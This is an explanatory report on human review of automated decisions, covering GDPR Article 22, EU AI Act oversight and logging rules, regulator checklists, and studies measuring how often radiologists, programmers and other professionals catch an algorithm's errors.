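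The advantage of this design is that an employer can't escape the rules by adding a person. The rules apply because that person relies on the machine, and they require her to look beyond its output. SmarterArticles is still sceptical, because she may only be checking the system against its own numbers. For example, a supervisor could "corroborate" a low productivity score with a personnel file that contains three earlier warnings from the same software.

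Enforcement also looks weak. Penalties are at most 500 dollars per violation, and workers can't sue under the law. An employer that illegally dismissed 126 people, the number of drivers Uber gave for 2021, would owe at most 63,000 dollars if each dismissal counted as one violation.

### Three versions of the benefits office

The imaginary benefits office could run its software in three ways. In the *automated* version, the software stops the payment and sends the letter, while the director reads the monthly totals. In the *signed* version, a caseworker receives a list of names and scores and approves all the stops at once. In the *investigated* version, the caseworker reads each file, tries to reach the household and continues the payment if she finds a good reason to.

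| Version | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | Solely automated, so unlawful unless legislation authorises it and provides safeguards | Solely automated, but generally lawful with the four safeguards |
| Signed | Probably solely automated, with the same result | Probably solely automated, with the same result |
| Investigated | Probably a person's decision | Probably a person's decision |

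The automated version is easy to classify. The signed version resembles the Krakow team at its worst, and the office would have trouble showing that the caseworker influenced the decision. The investigated version resembles the case of the driver Uber interviewed, but it would still have to meet any separate duties under the EU's AI Act.

Many offices probably fall between the signed and investigated versions. Suppose the caseworker has four minutes per claim, reads the payroll record and overrides one recommendation in 50. She has the authority to disagree and some of the relevant information. But payments still stop in 98 per cent of the cases where the software recommends it, which looks much like the banks' reliance on SCHUFA. Seeded cases would help the office tell whether she is deferring to the software or the software is usually right, and the results would be better evidence of her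 involvement than her signature.

Her involvement can also vary from one claim to the next. She might read the first ten files and approve the other 20 without opening them. If a court followed the Amsterdam approach, it could treat the first ten as her decisions and the other 20 as solely automated, even though all 30 households received the same letter.

### What a nominal reviewer is worth

In the redundancy case, the caseworker took 17 minutes to reach a decision. If 70 claims a week pass the software's threshold, checking them all at that pace takes about 20 hours, while approving them at 30 seconds each takes 35 minutes. In the EU, the office could use those 30-second approvals to assert that no decision was solely automated. It could then run the system without the legislation it would otherwise need, and would not offer households the explanation or human intervention that Article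 22 decisions require.

The assertion would probably fail in court, but a household would have to challenge it first. If the letter carries a caseworker's name, the household has little reason to suspect that she never opened the file. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. Enforcement is also slow. The French drivers complained to the CNIL in 2020, and the fine came six years later.

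The UK has given offices less reason to pretend that a person makes their decisions, because they can usually automate openly if they provide the safeguards. An office can still use a nominal reviewer to avoid providing them, however, and a household that the general ban would once have protected may now lose its money first and have to contest the decision afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests presuming that a system is automated where reviewers rely on it heavily, which would reduce the incentive further. The office would then benefit from the caseworker's 35 minutes only if it could show that the caseworker had used them to decide.

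## What official frameworks ask of human oversight and logging

A benefits office whose caseworkers investigate every claim probably falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but its software still comes under the EU's AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The list therefore covers software that advises a caseworker as well as software that stops the payment itself. It also includes credit scoring, recruitment and decisions to end someone's work contract, so it would probably cover software that removes drivers from Uber.

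A supplier can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for an assessment. That argument fails if the system profiles people, and using a household's records to estimate whether it still qualifies is very likely profiling. The Act may not cover simpler software that applies a fixed formula, such as Robodebt's division by 26, because it covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output.

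### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

The Act divides the work between a *provider* and a *deployer*. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system. If the benefits office buys its software, the supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer. An office that builds its own software is both.

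Article 14 applies mainly to the provider. The current text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to implement. The benefits supplier might build a button that continues a payment, show the age of the payroll data beside each score, and explain in the instructions when a score is likely to be wrong.

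Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the regulator.

The Act doesn't set a minimum review time per claim. A supplier could write in its instructions that a proper review takes 15 minutes, and the office would have to follow them. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so it isn't obvious that an office allowing four minutes would break the law.

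Under the EU AI Act, oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so in route planning, a supervisor who can freeze the day's stops might be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

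The Act is also much more specific about the software's accuracy than about the reviewer's. Providers must test a system against measures they have defined in advance and declare its accuracy in the instructions. For human review, they only have to make it possible for reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A caseworker may be aware of this bias and still miss 20 of 50 wrong recommendations. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and describe how they will carry out oversight, but a description is much less than the trial with real caseworkers that Green wanted.

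### Logging events and recording reasons

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, let the provider follow its performance after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

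None of this requires a caseworker to record why she decided as she did. In the redundancy case, an event log could show that the payroll data arrived overnight, which model version ran, and that the score was 0.86. It would not show that she recognised a one-off redundancy payment, unless the office had given her somewhere to record it. Even for biometric identification, where Article 12 sets out minimum contents, the log must identify the people who verified a match but need not include their reasons.

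The office may still need the caseworker's reasons, because Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the office has logged only system events, somebody will have to reconstruct those reasons months later, possibly after the caseworker has left.

The retention periods also differ by type of record. The provider must keep the technical documentation, which includes a description of what the system optimises for, for ten years, but the log of an individual claim might last only six months. An investigator in 2035 could find out what the software was supposed to maximise in 2030 but not how it handled a particular family's claim. Six months is only the minimum, and an office whose claimants have longer than that to appeal would struggle to defend it as appropriate.

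### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply to benefits software and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as lifts and medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

The rules will apply to systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs its software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could wait more than two and a half years to comply. A private employer that does the same with a recruitment tool may never have to comply, which gives it a reason not to improve the tool.

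### Three unfinished standards

The Act leaves open which events a log should contain and how to tell whether oversight is effective. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to fill in such details. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, more than a year behind schedule. The listing for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the rules for benefits software apply. The draft is for providers in any sector. It uses a broad concept of an event, which covers a change in a sensor reading, a drop in accuracy, a change in security status, or an expected change that doesn't happen. If the benefits office's payroll feed failed to arrive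 one night, that would count as an event.

CEN's draft also says the log should let someone reconstruct how the system was working, in enough detail for a regulator or the provider to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a product check, so software that wrongly stops a family's allowance while working exactly as designed could pass it. The draft is stricter than the Act on retention, at least for irreversible harm, where providers would have to plan for logs to last until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. For an eviction, that could take much longer than six months.

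Most of the technical detail on logging is in an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European draft refers to. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the specification and the European one links it to the Act. As of June 2026, neither standard was finished, though ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage.

The companion draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, deals more directly with reviewers. DIN, Germany's standards body, released its edition on 7 August 2026. The contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) include three kinds of measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert goes off, and monitoring continuously. All three resemble Baum and Laux's switch more than their gate. Other sections cover reaction time, overloaded reviewers, and systems too fast for a person to intervene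 in real time. Another covers testing for automation bias, which could take providers beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. How much it adds will depend on whether providers have to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

### The Supervisor's twelve false assumptions

Data protection authorities give more guidance on the reviewer's day-to-day work. In its 2025 report, the EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong. The report also covers systems that follow fixed rules, so its advice would apply to something like Robodebt even if the AI Act did not.

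The two assumptions about the technology are that a system will only meet conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the UK's health service used, failed to recognise serious conditions such as heart attacks. A system can hand over a case only if someone has built a way to do it. The EDPS suggests that welfare software should alert a person when income records conflict with what a claimant has declared. This rule would have made sense for Robodebt, which treated such conflicts as evidence of a debt.

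Seven more assumptions concern people and machines working together. People assume that automation doesn't affect a reviewer's judgement, that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it, and that the reviewer has both the authority and the practical means to override it. They also assume that explanations help, that people and machines work better together, and that oversight can make up for poor software. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its suppliers relied on doctors to notice, but many doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge its recommendations.

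The last three conditions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. In the Basque Country, judges and police often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe partner violence. In Robodebt, the problem was partly intention, since managers set targets for the number of debt notices and staff processed many of them without checking them properly.

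These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Some are also poor examples. The EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator used for school grades in 2020 to show that reviewers may lack authority, but the group that lacked power was an external advisory panel, which did not review individual students' grades.

### The checklist of May 2026

The EDPS followed the report with a list of practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It helps EU institutions assess their own arrangements and is explicitly not a test of legal compliance. Its first part covers any system whose decisions or recommendations affect people, and its second covers staff who can suspend a system or disregard its output.

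The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift but gives no number. At the 17 minutes the caseworker spent on the redundancy case, one person could review 26 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. For high-stakes decisions the EDPS wants more than one person to review the case independently. With two reviewers, checking the 70 weekly stops would take about 40 hours instead of 20. Reviewers should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system when they suspect a wider fault, without risking punishment. A caseworker who noticed that the payroll feed was two months old could then protect every household, instead of correcting only the claims assigned to her.

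Several items concern evidence that reviewers catch errors. The institution should record and analyse every override, regularly insert seeded cases, and measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond to them. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they found them. A benefits office would also have to use fictional claims, so that no real family loses money when a caseworker misses one.

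The checklist also recommends auditing a sample of the decision logs, for example 10 per cent, covering different outcomes. The earlier figures for a single caseworker show why an office needs this in addition to analysing overrides. Analysing her 49 overrides would reveal the 19 false ones but not the 20 wrong recommendations she accepted, which are among the 951 she left alone. A random 10 per cent sample of those 951 would contain two of the wrong recommendations on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none. If the software makes few errors, seeded cases are a quicker way to estimate her detection rate.

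Sampling also does little for households outside the sample, and it usually finds errors after they have done harm. The EDPS therefore suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. But high-confidence outputs also need checking, since reviewers are probably less likely to question them when they are wrong.

The checklist includes override frequency as a performance measure. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly shouldn't be in use at all. A rise in overrides might therefore mean caseworkers have become more careful, the software has become worse, or both. A manager who simply set a target for overrides would make the figure useless.

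### The Dutch tool

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after a consultation that began in March. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes the guidance as imposing requirements, but the authority's own *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents it as practical help for organisations and leaves open when a decision significantly affects someone. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the guidance consists of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.

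*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives examples of what a reviewer can add. An algorithm might flag a payment as suspiciously large because of a misplaced comma, or misread an address field left blank because the person's address is protected. A reviewer can recognise either problem, but only if she can see the original data and ask for more. If she can consider only the algorithm's inputs, the decision may still count as solely automated.

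The draft also covers how the screen can influence a reviewer. A red risk score may suggest guilt before the reviewer has read the file. If reviewers work down a list in alphabetical order, people from Amsterdam may receive more scrutiny than people from Zoetermeer. The authority suggests having reviewers make some decisions without the algorithm and comparing the results. It also suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has selected, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they review is suspect.

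Like the EDPS, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends seeded cases, which it calls mystery shopping, and treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. It is more concerned than the EDPS about how monitoring affects the people being monitored. When Poland introduced its system for sorting job seekers, a trainer warned staff not to correct the results because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves, and advisers rarely went against the algorithm.

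Recording every override could have the same effect in a benefits office. The office could reduce the problem by examining accepted recommendations as closely as overrides, so that agreeing with the software is no longer the safe choice. It could also use the findings to fix the software and training before using them to judge anyone's performance.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has applied the idea to the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst. In its response to the authority's findings, the Belastingdienst reported three concerns. One was that meaningful human intervention after automated selection was not always present, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it. The authority asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 to test the selection tools against the law. As in the Uber case, the organisation had to show what its reviewers did.

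### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last revised in June 2025, specifies more directly when a person must decide. It covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. A department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where effects are fairly minor and reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

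Under such a scheme, the benefits office could probably automate a routine change of address but not a decision to withdraw a family's main income. The classification takes account of how easily a mistake can be undone, which Article 22 of the GDPR does only indirectly. Green's doubts about reviewers still apply at levels III and IV, but the directive also requires departments to test systems for unintended bias before use and to monitor outcomes on a schedule. These checks may reveal poor decisions, whether a person or a system made them.

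In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 applies to federal agencies. An AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Advisory software can meet that definition, since an official may rely mainly on its recommendation. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training, a way to appeal, and human oversight where practicable. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

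The memorandum also requires an appropriate fail-safe. For the benefits office, this might be a rule that payments continue when the payroll feed is late, which would protect families even if no reviewer noticed the delay.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in 2023, is voluntary and covers any organisation. It recommends that organisations define the roles of people working with AI, document and assess their oversight processes, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In July 2025 the White House called for a revision, but the topics it wanted removed, such as misinformation and climate change, have little to do with oversight. The framework is flexible enough to fit almost any system, so it is too general for the benefits office to use in judging whether its caseworkers'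 reviews are good enough.

| Framework | Who must review | What is recorded | How long it is kept | What proof of effectiveness is asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Competent, trained people with authority and support; approval of each case not generally required | System events | Logs at least six months; technical documentation ten years | Tests of the system and a description of oversight; no detection rate for reviewers |
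| EDPS checklist, voluntary | Trained staff; more than one for high-stakes decisions | All overrides, and the grounds for decisions | No set period | Error detection rate, seeded cases, sampled logs |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tool, guidance | Someone who understands the algorithm and can overrule it | The policy on human intervention and where it occurs in the process | No set period | Override rates, seeded cases, complaints |
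| Canada's directive | Levels I and II: nobody has to; levels III and IV: a person makes the final decision | Decisions and the impact assessment | General government record rules | Tests before use and scheduled monitoring of outcomes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained staff, where practicable | Impact assessment and any waivers | No set period for decision logs | Tests before use and continuing monitoring |
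| NIST framework, voluntary | The organisation decides | Roles and oversight processes | No set period | The organisation's own assessment |

The binding rules in the table mostly require that the system works and that somebody is in charge of it. Only the two sets of European guidance, which are not binding, recommend that an organisation plant errors and count how many its reviewers find.

### Optimisers outside the rules

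Software that cools a data centre can act every five minutes without a person's approval and fall outside most of these requirements. Article 22 of the GDPR and the Canadian directive don't apply because the software makes no decisions about individuals. The Dutch tool's advice for reviewers doesn't apply either, because no one reviews the software's actions. The US memorandum would cover the software only if a federal agency used it in a way that significantly affected rights or safety. Only the NIST framework clearly applies, and it is voluntary.

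The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The July 2026 amendment excludes systems used solely for "performance optimisation", efficiency or convenience where safety isn't involved, so an optimiser that only lowers a data centre's electricity bill would normally fall outside the list. But under the same amendment, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

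The effect of a failure may therefore matter more than the software's purpose. One site where Luo and colleagues tested their cooling optimiser included a clinic. If a fault there could make a treatment room dangerously hot, the supplier might struggle to rely on the exclusion. Its case would be stronger if separate controls reliably prevented this. The exclusion applies less clearly to grid software, because a tool that recommends switching to prevent overloads deals with the safety of the electricity supply even if an operator makes the final choice.

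Leaving an ordinary cooling optimiser outside the rules seems reasonable, because its errors are quick to spot and easy to undo. But the operator's own engineers then decide which events to log, how long to keep the records and when a person should step in. Google's engineers included eight safety mechanisms, but a company with less to lose from an overheated server hall could include fewer.

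## Whether reviewers notice the algorithm's errors

Researchers have run the kind of test that the European guidance recommends, planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers find. Radiologists, programmers and others have missed a large share of the errors, although the share missed varies greatly with the task, the kind of error and the reviewer's experience. In some studies, the problem was instead that professionals paid too little attention to the software for its mistakes to affect them much.

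Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such results with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. For a reviewer, the signal is a wrong output. The theory separates two things that a detection rate combines: *sensitivity*, how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and *response bias*, how readily she reports an error when she has some evidence of one.

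### Sensitivity and the willingness to intervene

Suppose the benefits caseworker feels some degree of suspicion about every recommendation. Wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look normal. She overrides the software whenever her suspicion passes a certain level, called her *criterion*, *c*. Her sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d prime"), is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong recommendations and her average suspicion of correct ones.

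Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Here *H* is the detection rate and *F* is the false override rate. Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(0.5) is zero and rates below 0.5 give negative numbers.

A caseworker who overrides 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the correct ones has a *d*′ of about 1.39 and a criterion, *c*, of about 0.95, because Z(0.40) is about −0.25 and Z(0.05) is about −1.64. A *d*′ of zero would mean that her overrides had no connection with the software's errors. The positive criterion means that she is reluctant to intervene.

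With the same sensitivity and a different criterion, her results would change like this:

| Criterion | Detection rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50, very reluctant | 21% | 1% |
| 0.95, as measured | 40% | 5% |
| 0, neutral | 76% | 24% |

If a manager tells her to be more careful, she may only move down this table, catching more errors but also overturning more correct recommendations. The caseworker in the earlier example, who caught 60 per cent of the errors with a false override rate of 2 per cent, has a similar criterion of 0.90 but a *d*′ of 2.31. This means she is about as suspicious of the recommendations as her colleague but better at telling which ones are wrong.

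Reluctance isn't necessarily a fault. A criterion of 0.95 means that this caseworker overrides the software once the evidence is about 3.7 times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one. (The natural logarithm of that ratio is *c* times *d*′.) The best ratio depends on how rare errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the software recommends stopping 1,000 payments and 50 of those recommendations are wrong, so there are 19 correct ones for each wrong one. At the office's own prices, overriding a correct stop wastes 600 euros and accepting a wrong one costs 2,400. The best ratio is then

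19 × 600 ÷ 2,400 = 4.75,

so she should be slightly more reluctant than she is. If one recommendation in five were wrong, the ratio would be 1 and she should be neutral. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly treats over-reliance and reflexive suspicion as opposite mistakes, in which the reviewer's criterion doesn't suit the stakes.

The same paper warns that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and it recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones. For the benefits office, one such statement might describe a household whose income really did double in a month. Small tests also need a correction. If a caseworker catches all ten errors, her detection rate is 100 per cent and the formula gives an infinite *d*′. Adding a half to the number caught and one to the total lowers the rate to 95 per cent,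 which gives a usable *d*′.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

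| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who gives the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion must have overridden it, and one who gives a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion has made a false override. The inexperienced group therefore corrected about 20 per cent of the wrong suggestions and overrode about 20 per cent of the correct ones, so on these averages their *d*′ was close to zero. The very experienced group corrected 46 per cent of the wrong suggestions and overrode 18 per cent of the correct ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.8. The real detection rates may have been higher, because a reader could reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.

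Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that experience reduces deference without removing it, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to a working clinic.

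A newer study, published in July 2026 by a team under Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, does include unaided reading. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes it in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without help, and again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The readers typically found 71 per cent of these cancers on their own, but 39 per cent with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intensively when using the tool.

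In the 14 cases with false alarms, by contrast, the readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39 per cent compared with 21 per cent alone. They could apparently dismiss a mark on something harmless, perhaps because it gave them a particular spot to judge. When the tool marked nothing, they had no such prompt to look again. If an office asks reviewers to open only flagged cases, they have no chance to catch problems in the cases the tool fails to flag.

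Evidence is mixed on whether experienced reviewers notice more of the algorithm's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, one or two unusually independent specialists could explain the difference from the 2023 mammogram results.

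People also defer to bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. A confident supervisor might mislead the benefits caseworker as easily as an algorithm could.

### Code that passed its tests

Radiologists have the image in front of them, but people who supervise AI agents often have to judge work that they neither produced nor followed closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the programs. Two of the six programs were correct, two had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and two had a defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that the tests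 covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. They were not idle in the other cases. The researchers traced how far each check got:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
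| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in another way, through general checks or by reading the code. Participants most often failed early, when they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would never reveal this defect, whereas testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, a participant produced evidence of this kind but didn't see what it meant.

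People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. However, someone who has noticed a problem needs time to fix it, so longer reviews may be partly a result of detection rather than its cause.

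Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Detection varied even more by task, from 8 per cent on one to 75 per cent on another, so the overall rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. That rate also can't be converted into a *d*′ without knowing how often participants wrongly changed correct code.

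### Professionals who paid little attention to the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done a task. The "job applicants" had added up numbers for five minutes, and the "borrowers" had decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

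Some participants chose alone. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions, or from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants with an AI which type it was, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either system completely. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice) rather than automation bias.

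The generic AI still influenced participants. Its recommendations strongly favoured men, and people who saw them slightly favoured men, whereas people who chose alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the preference for some nationalities. The researchers had announced the problem beforehand, so none of this was a failure to notice it. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness, a priority that a warning label would not change.

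Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that researchers have to choose a standard of unfairness before they can measure how well people detect unfair outputs. Every output of the generic AI is suspect if unfairness means that the software used gender at all, but only some are if it means that equally capable men and women received different grades. The same overrides would therefore produce different detection rates under the two standards.

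College admissions staff also seem to have resisted the scores they saw. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university that was using software to rate applicants from 1 to 10. They built two models of similar accuracy, which gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

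Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1, so the result does not rule out a sizeable effect. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a rise of 1 point would increase their chance of admission by about a quarter.

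Neither score was known to be wrong, so the officers weren't detecting errors. Someone who gives a score little weight is safe from its mistakes but gains little from it when it is right. These officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score mainly to help direct their attention. A caseworker with a payroll record and four minutes has much less to weigh against a score.

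*Keeping an Eye on AI* also points out that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracy and bias, citing a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Lee and colleagues mention a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A reviewer who behaved like that would have a *d*′ below zero, and making her more willing to intervene would not help.

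### What changes detection

Showing reviewers the software's reasons could help them notice its errors. If the screen shows that a redundancy payment was counted as regular income, the caseworker can look for the redundancy letter. But, as Green warned, an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Benk and Miller tested this with 290 members of the public, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time.

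Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. This threshold, called the criterion, averaged 1.16 without AI. It was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. People who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their criterion shifted just as much. The criterion concerns the puzzle, not the AI's mistakes, so the result is only indirect evidence of how explanations affect oversight. Still, an office that compared only accuracy would have missed the change. In a benefits office, a similar shift might mean more families wrongly cut off and fewer wrongly paid, with the same total number of errors.

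Sánchez cautions that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and that two methods can give contradictory reasons for the same output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. An explanation is therefore probably most useful when it directs the reviewer to a fact she can verify in the file.

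A confidence score can also help by showing where a second opinion is worth having. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that people may do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a benefits caseworker who is right on 80 per cent of any group of claims might use one of two programs. Program A is right on 90 claims in 100 but always reports the same confidence. She can't tell which ten are wrong, so she does best by accepting everything and gets 90 right. Program B is right on only 85. It reports high confidence on 70 claims, of which it gets 69 right, and low confidence on the other 30, of which it gets 16 right. If she accepts the first group and decides the second herself, she gets 69 + 24 = 93 right. The gain would shrink if she were less accurate on the low-confidence claims than on the rest.

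Another approach is to have the reviewer think before she sees an answer. One group in Benk and Miller's experiment received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and their criterion stayed close to that of people working alone. They also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9 for those who simply received a recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues for combining independent judgements from the person and the AI, instead of having one advise the other. This protects the person's view from the AI's influence, but someone still has to decide what happens to a household when the two disagree.

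Designers can also use what Dissanayake and colleagues describe as *cognitive forcing functions*, which push people to engage with a problem before or while they receive AI help. For instance, a screen might hide the recommendation until the caseworker enters her own estimate. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures can reduce over-reliance. A tester would also need the false override rate to know whether the measures improve sensitivity, because people who accept less wrong advice may be accepting less advice of any kind.

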